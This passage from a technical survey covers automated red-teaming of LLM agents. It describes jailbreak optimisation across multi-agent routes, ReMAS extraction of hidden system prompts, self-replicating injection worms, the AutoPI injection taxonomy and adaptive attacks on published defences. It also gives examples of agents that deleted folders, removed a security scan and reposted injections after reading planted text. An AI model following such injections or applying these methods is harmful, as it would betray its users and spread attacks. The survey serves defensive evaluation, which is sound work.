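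The attacker first chooses the routes. If $f(u,v)$ is the number of tokens it sends from agent $u$ to agent $v$, and $G(u,v)$ is the risk per token that a filter on that link catches the attack, it looks for the routes that carry the most tokens to the target and, among those, minimises

$$\sum_{(u,v)} G(u,v)\,f(u,v).$$

Suppose the first agent can receive 60 tokens and forward up to 40 along each of three routes, with risks of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 per token. The best plan sends 40 tokens along the first route and 20 along the second, for a total risk of 2. Sending those 20 along the third route instead would raise the total risk to 6.

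The attacker then writes the pieces $C_1,\dots,C_K$. It uses GCG's method of replacing tokens with the help of gradients, but it averages the loss over every order in which the pieces could arrive:

$$\mathcal{L}(C)=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}-\log p\left(x^*\mid C_{\pi(1)},\dots,C_{\pi(K)}\right)$$

In this formula, $x^*$ is the response the attacker wants and $\pi$ is one ordering of the pieces. Three pieces have 6 orderings and five have 120. Sampling some of the orderings at each step saves time but makes the attack succeed less often. In one test, the attack succeeded 56% of the time with 64 sampled orderings, about half of the total, and 17% of the time with 32. Eight pieces would have 40,320 orderings, so the method probably works only for attacks split into a few pieces.

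On the JailbreakBench requests, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on Mistral 7B, 73% on Llama 2 7B and 46% on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary GCG succeeded 32%, 2% and 0% of the time. GCG was not designed for text that arrives in pieces, so the gap mostly shows how much it helps to plan for split text. All three models are small open models from 2023 and 2024.

The attacker does all its learning in advance and then sends a fixed message. It has to know part of the network and the target's architecture, but the model it optimises on doesn't have to match the target exactly. Text it optimised on Llama 2 also worked on Mistral 71% of the time.

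Structure had the opposite effect to the one He, Lin and colleagues found. Complete networks were the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of about 78%, and chains the least, with about 60%. This is probably because the two attacks have different aims. Extra connections can help the defence when an attacker wants to change a group's answer, because the attacker has to get past the other agents' objections. But if the attacker only needs to deliver text to one agent, extra connections help the attack by providing more capacity and more ways around the filters. A designer can't choose the safest structure without knowing which kind of attack to expect.

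### Getting past a coordinator

Khan and colleagues' attack also depends on agents forwarding text unchanged. In many systems, a coordinator reads the user's request, picks a specialised sub-agent and rewrites the request for it. This rewriting would probably stop a string of carefully chosen tokens from working.

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReMAS, an attacker trained for systems of this kind. ReMAS acts as an ordinary user and tries to make a sub-agent reveal its hidden instructions. It is given only the sub-agent's name or function, such as translation. Its request has to make the coordinator choose the translation agent, survive the rewriting, and then persuade that agent to reveal instructions it has been told to keep secret.

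ReMAS splits this work between two models, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The first rewrites a known extraction prompt to make it more effective and trains directly against the sub-agents. The second writes a wrapper around that prompt and trains against the coordinator. At test time, each model writes once and the system receives a single request.

The first model's reward compares the sub-agent's response $y$ with its real instructions $s$. With the settings in the experiments, it is

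$$R=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(y,s)}{\max(|y|,|s|)}\right)+\frac12\exp\left(-3\,\frac{\big||y|-|s|\big|}{|s|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths in words and $\text{Lev}$ counts the words one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If the instructions have 100 words and the response repeats 80 of them exactly and omits the rest, the first half of the formula gives 0.40 and the second 0.27, for a total of 0.67. Partial leaks earn partial rewards, so the attacker can learn before it ever extracts a complete set of instructions.

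Under this formula, a response of exactly 100 words earns at least 0.5 even if it reveals nothing, because its length is right. This could mislead the attacker during training, but it doesn't inflate the final results, because those come from a GPT-4o judge that compared the system's response with the real instructions.

The second model earns a similar reward for making the text that the coordinator forwards resemble the extraction prompt. This reward is zero if the coordinator picks the wrong sub-agent. Both rewards require information from inside the system, so training is grey-box, although testing is black-box.

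The first model also uses a pool of rewrites that raised the reward, modelled on AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library. Drawing mostly on the best entries made its prompts more alike, so during training the program gives it a random strategy 30% of the time. In an ablation, the pool accounted for most of the gain in success, and the random choices generally added a little more.

The table averages the results over seven kinds of sub-agent. Its last column divides the second figure by the first, on the assumption that an attack must reach the right sub-agent to extract the instructions.

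| Attack | Reached the right sub-agent | Extracted its instructions | Extracted them once it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| TAP | 20% | 4% | 21% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| ReMAS | 99% | 81% | 81% |

PAIR and TAP reached the right sub-agent less often than the one time in three expected if the coordinator had chosen at random. Routing was only part of the problem. At its current rate of extraction, AutoDAN-Turbo would have succeeded only about 34% of the time even if it had always reached the right sub-agent.

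ReMAS had several advantages in this comparison. Each of its models made about 108,000 attempts in training, judging by the settings. The hidden instructions in the tests were new, but every sub-agent had the same secrecy paragraph as in training, and the extraction prompts came from the same set of 600. The systems also ran on small models, mainly Qwen3-8B. When Jia and colleagues switched to four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the requests still reached the right sub-agent at least 99% of the time, but average extraction fell to between 48% and 64%. They didn't test any leading commercial model.

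### Messages that copy themselves

A message can also make an agent pass the attack on to other agents. Suppose the stranger writes an email asking the agent to add a lunch appointment and to include the whole email in its next reply. If the recipient's agent reads that reply and does the same, the request spreads without further work by the attacker. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way a worm.

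Whether it spreads widely depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. If an infected agent sends the message to $c$ other agents, and each of them has a chance $p$ of passing it on, the average number of new infections is

$$R = c \times p.$$

The message spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. If each agent has 4 contacts and a 30% chance of infecting each one, $R$ is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Starting from one agent, the message would infect an average of about 32 agents in ten rounds, as long as plenty remained uninfected. If a defence lowered the chance to 20%, $R$ would be 0.8, and the message would reach an average of only five agents, however long it ran. A 30% success rate that looks moderate in a test of one agent can therefore be enough for a worm if agents have several contacts. Long-term memory can make this worse, because an agent that stores the message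 may send it again in later sessions.

In 2024, *ComPromptMized* introduced Morris II, a worm that targets applications built on generative AI (the abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*). The same year, *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, used text that told each agent to carry out the attacker's task and repeat the text in its own output.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues altered an image in advance and simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and shared pictures. One infected agent was enough for the image to spread exponentially. Agents forward the same image file, so the copies don't degrade, whereas a model that repeats text may paraphrase it. Khan and colleagues point out that the simulation put no limits on messages between agents. In both *Prompt Infection* and *Agent Smith*, the attack stayed the same as it spread, and the models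 tested are now obsolete.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The finding came from GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trains against its own models. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), it dates from 27 June and involved only simulated tools. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report, says that OpenAI had added a goal to the training. An injection had to achieve its usual objective and also make the target repeat the injection somewhere that others could read. So the attacker was searching for self-replication and didn't come across it by chance.

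In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the entire email below the reply. The agent complies, so the recipient receives the same hidden instructions.

Other attacks did more damage. A false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection imitated the notes an agent keeps when it shortens a long conversation, and got the agent to remove a security scan from a software build script. In a Slack workspace, a series of messages that each seemed relevant gradually drew the agent away from the user's task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

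Attackers other than GPT-Red found some of these attacks. CBINEWS reports that a GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks against a target based on the same model. GPT-5.5 running in Codex found the Slack attack, with GPT-5.5 also as the target.

Morris II and *Prompt Infection* had shown the basic mechanism two years before OpenAI published its finding, which OpenAI said it was publishing because the type of attack was new. The finding adds evidence that an automated attacker can find such injections against much more recent models, including GPT-5.5.

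Cross also notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The examples therefore don't measure $R$, which depends on how many other agents read the copy and how many of those repeat it. OpenAI reported no cases outside its simulations. It has made self-replication one of GPT-Red's training goals and expects future models to resist such injections better.

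Cross suggests further controls outside the model, each of which would lower one of the two numbers in the formula. Requiring a person to approve bulk messages would reduce the number of contacts. Checking that messages between agents follow a fixed format would make copying harder. For example, a calendar agent that accepts only a date, a time and a guest's name leaves little room for an injection to copy itself, although the agent could still accept a false appointment.

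### Scoring a failure of the whole system

These attacks use feedback at different stages and count different things as success:

| Attack | When the attacker uses feedback | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-middle | Before each new message to the victim | The chosen behaviour appears in the system's final output |
| Agents Under Siege | While writing the text, which is then fixed | The target agent gives a harmful response |
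| ReMAS | During training, followed by one attempt per test | The system's response reveals the sub-agent's instructions |
| Prompt Infection | Never, since people wrote the text | Agents carry out the attacker's task and pass the text on |
| Agent Smith | While altering the image, which is then fixed | Agents misbehave and pass the image on |
| OpenAI's injections | During the search for an injection | One agent carries out the attacker's task and copies the injection |

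A score based only on the final output best reflects what a user would experience, but, as with attacks on memory, it doesn't show which step failed. Jia and colleagues report separate figures for routing and extraction, which show a developer which agent to repair. Scoring only the final output can also hide a weakness. If a third agent always removes the unwanted lunch appointment, the system looks secure, but the calendar agent still obeys the attacker and would do so in any product without that check.

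## Comparing attackers and reading their success rates

Some attackers can start on a new target immediately, while others first need tens of thousands of queries. The table compares the main attackers. "Access" means the information an attacker receives, regardless of the label in its paper.

| Attacker | Searches over | Feedback | What persists | Access | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
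| GCG | A string of tokens | Gradients | The current string | White-box | None |
| PAIR | One prompt | The response and a judge's yes or no | One conversation, until the search ends | Black-box | None |
| TAP | One prompt | The response and a judge's score | The ten best prompts, until the search ends | Black-box | None |
| Rainbow Teaming | Prompts of many kinds | A judge's comparison of two responses | An archive | Black-box | At least 32,000 candidates per archive |
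| AutoDAN-Turbo | One prompt | A judge's score | A strategy library | Black-box | About 60,000 model calls |
| AutoRISE | A program that writes prompts | Success rates | The program and research notes | Black-box | $116 for two runs |
| PIMiner | Planted text | Success or failure, and the target's run | A strategy library | Grey-box in training, black-box in tests | Up to 1,600 attempts |
| RL-Hammer | Planted text | Success or failure on two targets | Model weights | Black-box | About 99,000 attempts |
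| Climbing the Hill | Planted text | Success or failure on increasingly robust targets | Model weights | Black-box | About 90,000 target calls |
| GPT-Red | Planted text, images or user messages | The target's run, token probabilities and judges' comments | Model weights | At least grey-box | As much compute as reinforcement learning for a production model |
| MUZZLE | Planted text and its place | The trace and a judge's diagnosis | Nothing after the scenario | Grey-box | None |
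| AutoDojo | One planted text for many tasks | The number of tasks it hijacked | A ranking of texts | Black-box | None |
| EvoBreak | Tasks that leave lessons in memory | The stored lessons | Model weights | Grey-box | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| ReMAS | One request to a group of agents | How much of a hidden text leaks | Model weights | Grey-box in training, black-box in tests | About 108,000 attempts for each of two models |
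| AutoPI | Planted text | Success or failure, the transcript and a judge's diagnosis | Nothing after the scenario | Grey-box | None |

Damianakis and Psounis, who built AutoPI, estimated the figure for Climbing the Hill. They reran one of the three stages used to train its attacker.

The table has no column for success rates because the published figures measure different things and don't show which attacker is best. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, for example, AutoInject reached 11%, PISmith 38% and PIMiner 53%. AutoInject's figure covers all 949 pairings of user task and attacker goal, with up to 260 queries for each. PIMiner's covers 30 pairings with ten attempts each, and Wang and colleagues copied PISmith's figure from the PISmith paper.

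### One attempt or a hundred

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. Two papers could therefore correctly report success rates of 5% and 99% for the same attacker and target.

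Measured rates usually rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan's test of a 2025 model. The table compares these results with two simple calculations.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Independent attempts, 4.7% each | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
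| Half the scenarios at 10% per attempt, half at zero | 5.0% | 32.6% | 50.0% |

The second calculation fits better because scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, the formula applies to each of the $n$ scenarios separately:

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Attacks succeed within a few attempts in the easy scenarios and may never succeed in the hard ones. PISmith is a more extreme case against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, where it succeeded 24% of the time with one attempt and 38% with ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success in every scenario, the rate with ten attempts would have been 94%.

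An attacker that learns from its failures can also do better on its tenth attempt than on its first, which pushes the curve the other way. So testers can't calculate the success rate at a hundred attempts from the rate at one. They have to make the hundred attempts, and a report that gives the whole curve is much more useful than one that gives a single point.

### What counts as a success

A judge's mistakes accumulate over attempts too. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and the search stops at the first marked success. An attacker that never works would appear to break 10% of scenarios within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. A judge that looks accurate on single responses can therefore be too unreliable for a long search.

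Judges' measured error rates are often much larger than 1%, as in *AgenticRed* and the injection tests by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr. Changing the judge can also shrink one attacker's lead over another, as it did for TAP over PAIR.

A tester can reduce these errors by having a second judge, or preferably a checker, regrade the attacks the search found, and by rerunning each attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the IPI Arena competition, and many didn't work reliably on the model they had already broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. ASR@k counts a scenario as broken after one success, so a lucky attack counts as much as one that works every time.

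The definition of success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In most IPI Arena scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes the harmful action and conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge's criteria, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. Under AgentDojo's rule, which ignores what the agent tells the user, the rate would have been nearly twice as high. Dziemian and colleagues based the judge's threshold of 7 out of 10 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

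A target may also fail to carry out the attacker's goal because it can't do the task. Damianakis and Psounis accounted for this by giving each AgentDojo goal to their target as an ordinary user request, up to 50 times. The share of goals the target completed at least once is a rough ceiling on any attacker's success rate. Few papers report such a ceiling, so readers tend to assume it is 100%.

### People against thirteen models

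In the competition behind IPI Arena, 464 people attacked agents over three weeks for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The site hid the models' names. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues report the success rate per attempt, 3.2%, but the rate per submission is 12.8%.

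Attacks succeeded against all thirteen models, which have since been superseded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. People still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios (35%). They made about 12,000 attempts on that model, or roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, people would be expected to break about 80% of the scenarios, so here too some scenarios were much harder than others.

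On the same model, PIMiner broke one of its 21 test scenarios, or 4.8%, with ten attempts at each. The crowd that reached 35% had thirty times as many attempts, so it may be a stronger attacker than PIMiner or may only have tried for longer.

Successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. People kept finding attacks on even the most robust models, although a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. In each of the four most widely applicable families of attacks, a single user wrote all the attacks. The largest family described the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An average over all participants, such as the 13% that OpenAI compared with GPT-Red's 84%, is therefore a poor measure of what the best human attackers can do.

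Attacks that broke robust models also worked more often on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who develops attacks on a cheap, vulnerable model and replays them on a robust one will probably overestimate the robust one's safety.

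### AutoPI's sweep through a list of techniques

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis released in November 2026, searches for many different ways to break a target. It works through PIAtlas, their taxonomy, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The classes correspond to things a model has to determine about a piece of text, such as where it came from and whether there is a good reason to follow it. The examples below again use the stranger who wants a lunch appointment in the calendar.

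| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text's force as an instruction | The appointment takes priority over the summary | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source | The text imitates an error message from the email tool | 5 | 14 |
| Its legibility | The request is in another language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | The sender claims authority | 7 | 32 |
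| The situation | The request is part of a story about an assistant | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | The agent is to answer in a format that leaves no room to decline | 3 | 18 |

For each scenario, the full version of AutoPI works as follows:

1. It tries a seed, an existing attack template. On AgentDojo, this is the strongest template that comes with the benchmark.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy. The attacker model reads the definition of each of the 132 sub-techniques and writes one short line that uses it. It also sees the document that will contain the line, so that it can match the style.
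3. It returns to the lines that failed. A judge reads each failed run, picks the reason from a fixed list (the agent might have treated the line as data, for example) and adds one sentence of explanation. The attacker then writes up to three variants that keep the same sub-technique.

This allows 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario, and the search stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis also tested a version that skips the sweep and rewrites the seed up to 600 times. This seed strategy doesn't use the taxonomy and resembles PAIR with a good starting point and many attempts.

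### Four attackers at equal cost

Damianakis and Psounis then compared AutoPI with Climbing the Hill, PIMiner and AutoDojo on the same target, the open model Qwen3.6-35B. They aimed to give each attacker the same amount of computing. An equal number of attempts would have been unfair, because PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens before each attempt, while AutoPI's writes a single line. The full AutoPI run on AgentDojo generated 147 million tokens, equivalent to about 51 hours of computing on one graphics processor. They used this as the budget for the other attackers, including their training.

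The table shows the share of scenarios that each attacker broke. All of them stayed within that budget except AutoDojo, which used about three times its share, so its 62.2% is an upper limit. AutoDojo doesn't support AgentDojo's office tasks, so the third column leaves them out. The last column counts the techniques in PIAtlas that produced at least one success in a separate test, where the rival attackers had more than their equal share of computing.

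| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | All tasks | Without office tasks | Techniques, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |
| AutoPI, seed strategy | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| AutoPI, sweep without variants | 133 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26 |
| AutoDojo | About 100 | – | 62.2% | 21 |
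| AgentDojo's template alone | 1 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 |

No version of AutoPI was best at everything. The seed strategy broke 68.2% of the scenarios but found the fewest techniques of the adaptive attackers. The full sweep found 31 techniques, though it broke fewer than half of the scenarios. A developer who wants both the higher success rate and the wider range of techniques has to run both, which together broke 70.6% of the scenarios.

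Leaving out one group of tasks raised PIMiner's success rate by 24 points, with the same attacker, target and benchmark. Many differences in success rate between papers are smaller than that.

Climbing the Hill's lead is convincing because its attacker had never trained on AgentDojo or against this target model. Its first attempt succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 31.9% for PIMiner, which had built its library by practicing on AgentDojo against the same model.

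PIMiner and AutoDojo had a different handicap. Their own papers used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the attacks, but here both methods used Qwen3.6-35B. This makes the comparison cheaper and easier to reproduce, but it measures how well the methods work with a mid-sized attacker, which may not be their best performance. Early comparisons with Rainbow Teaming had the same problem.

A comparison at "equal cost" also depends on which resource is counted. AutoPI uses about 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time per attempt, compared with 14.4 for PIMiner, so a budget in computing time favours AutoPI when the target runs on the tester's own machines. The provider of a commercial model charges for every query and may notice an attack, so the number of queries matters too. In the tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, the full sweep made 44,500 calls to the target, Climbing the Hill 9,700 and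 PIMiner 6,100. Damianakis and Psounis set no equal-cost budgets for Haiku because their cost figures leave out the provider's fees.

On Haiku 5.5, no attacker broke more than 6.2% of the 97 AgentDojo scenarios. Both versions of AutoPI broke six, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and the template alone broke four. The paper's abstract describes AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', which is a difference of one or two scenarios. Six successes in 97 scenarios leaves an uncertainty range of about 3% to 13%, so the test can't rank the attackers. It does show that Haiku was far more robust than Qwen. The full sweep broke only two more scenarios than the template, despite making more than 500 further attempts per scenario after the template had failed.

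### Scoring an attacker by its own taxonomy

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and the coverage figures are counts of PIAtlas categories. AutoPI will therefore naturally cover more categories than an attacker that doesn't use PIAtlas, even if its attacks are no more varied in any other sense. Damianakis and Psounis recognised this problem and made several checks.

They first labelled each successful injection from its text alone, so that AutoPI got credit only for techniques that appeared in what it wrote. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 did the labelling without knowing which attacker had produced the injection, and a technique counted if two of the three agreed. In 73% of AutoPI's successful sweep lines, the labels matched the sub-technique it had been told to use, so the attacker model often wrote something other than what was asked.

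They then compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, the full sweep showed an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. This lead over PIMiner is much smaller than the lead of 31 to 22. The lead was wider, at 26.0 to 20.8, on the scenarios that the template alone couldn't break.

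The most independent check, which doesn't use the taxonomy, removes the attacker's goal from each injection, embeds the remaining text and measures the average distance between injections. Over all scenarios, AutoPI and PIMiner scored about the same under one embedding model, and PIMiner was ahead under another. On the scenarios that the template couldn't break, AutoPI led under both. RL-Hammer inflated measures like this with irrelevant text, but padding is unlikely to explain AutoPI's lead, because its attacker isn't rewarded for distance and its lines are short, with a median of 31 words.

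The result was reversed on IPI Arena, where eight successes from PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques and eight from the full sweep showed 8.8. PIMiner's injections combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's used fewer than two. Every technique in a text counts, even if it made no difference to the target. This favours long injections, so it can't explain AutoPI's lead on AgentDojo, where its rivals' texts also had more labels. But a safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's AgentDojo successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count.

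AutoPI's successful attacks seem moderately more varied than its rivals' on AgentDojo's harder scenarios, though it is clearer that the rivals' attacks are repetitive than exactly how the attackers rank. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks claimed authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation. Training a defender on those attacks would expose it to very little else. PIPETTE's experiments suggest that this lack of variety matters for the defence, but nobody has yet trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks to test whether its extra techniques help.

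Coverage also depends on how the taxonomy divides techniques. PIAtlas has 32 sub-techniques for reasons to comply and 13 for fictional situations. Dividing those classes differently would change every attacker's coverage and might change their order.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

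Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of four injection defences that work in different ways. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after that text. Meta-SecAlign trains the model to ignore planted instructions, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur anyway. The original tests had mostly used old attacks that weren't adapted to the defence, so the low success rates reflected those attacks more than the strength of the defences.

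Adaptation doesn't always help attackers. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences for Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. An adaptive attacker can do worse than a fixed one if it works on the wrong problem, as AutoDojo did when feedback from a filter made its texts less persuasive.

The attack success rate on Haiku 5.5 is far below the 95% against those four defences, which suggests that developers' own training has improved a great deal. However, the two studies used different attackers and budgets, and Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into each defence. Haiku might do worse against an attacker designed for it.

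### Defences that don't depend on wording

Some defences limit what planted text can do, however persuasive it is. In CaMeL, one model plans the agent's actions after reading only the user's request. Another model reads the emails and web pages but can't call tools, and ordinary software controls where the information may go. If the user asks for a summary of today's messages, the plan has no step that adds to the calendar, and a stranger's email can't add one. Rewording that email 529 times is therefore not a useful test of the defence.

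The attacker has to look for other openings, such as the vague requests that helped AutoDojo. If the user asks for the lunch in Sam's email to be added to the calendar, the plan includes the calendar, and a false time in the email may be copied into it. A rule might also permit too much, or the software that enforces it might have a bug. A good test would therefore vary the user's request, the permissions and the kind of information that flows into each action, then check whether anything forbidden happened, regardless of what the planted text looked like.

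Damianakis and Psounis partially tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that limit an agent's actions or the information behind them. They took injections that had succeeded against the undefended Qwen model in 351 scenarios and replayed each one once. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked, depending on the defence. The attacks had not been adapted to the defences, so these rates are lower limits on how often adapted attacks could succeed.

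The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. This drop should be reported beside the attack success rate, because a system that never lets outside text influence its actions is easy to secure but can't do tasks that depend on that text, such as booking the lunch that Sam proposed.

### How developers report their tests

AI developers now use adaptive attackers in their own safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the card's adaptive tests of coding and computer use deliberately favour the attacker, and both the card and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) support stating the number of attempts behind each success rate.

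Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This comparison is informative because both models faced the same test and number of attempts.

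Google rewards its attacker for finding new ways to manipulate the model, not for rewording old tricks. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. When the attacker could use only planted text that imitates a turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in 36% of scenarios.

The restricted attacker did much better. The general attacker evidently used many of its 150 attempts on weaker ideas, so its success rate understated how vulnerable the model was. An attacker that is free to try everything may still miss the technique that works best. This is the strongest argument for reporting results by technique, as AutoPI does. Google has not published which techniques its attacker used or how many of them succeeded.

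Some figures in these reports come from attacks that don't adapt to the model being tested. On IPI Arena, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of competition attacks that people wrote for models that are now obsolete. Damianakis and Psounis searched for new attacks on the same scenarios, so their success rates aren't comparable with the developers', even though the benchmark has the same name.

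Training can also move a weakness to a place the main test doesn't cover. Anthropic found that early versions of Opus 5.5, after learning to recognise injections in tool results, were more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted. A test that planted text only in tool results would have shown an improvement.

### What a low rate means

The browser result was zero successes in 129 scenarios. If the true success rate were $r$, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^{129}$, which falls below 5% once $r$ exceeds about 2.3%. So even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the result would be compatible with a true rate of 2%. They aren't a random sample, because someone designed them, and real attackers will look for situations the designers didn't include.

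A low success rate also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, found that the ranking of models changed when it added conversations of several messages to single-prompt tests.

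Resistance to injections also doesn't imply resistance to jailbreaks. Opus 5.5 had good results on injections, but it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's tests of agents without its production safeguards.

Within those limits, a low rate can be good evidence. It shows that a particular attacker mostly failed in a stated number of attempts. Most of these tests also give the attacker more help than it would have in practice, such as knowledge of the user's exact task and the freedom to fail any number of times without anyone noticing. An outsider who can plant one email and never learns what happened to it will usually do worse. But an agent used by millions of people may read a great many planted texts, and at a 0.1% success rate, every million attempts would still produce a thousand successes.

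For a low success rate to show that a target is robust, the attacks must also have failed because the target resisted them. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's attacker model declined some of the goals, so it produced no usable line for 24% of its sweep attempts. Scenarios that it never broke received an average of 378 real attempts instead of the planned 529. Anyone who reports a low rate should count such gaps and run the same attacker on a target known to be weak. AutoPI's 6.2% on Haiku 5.5 is credible partly because the same attacker model, with the same instructions, broke 43% to 68% of AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen.
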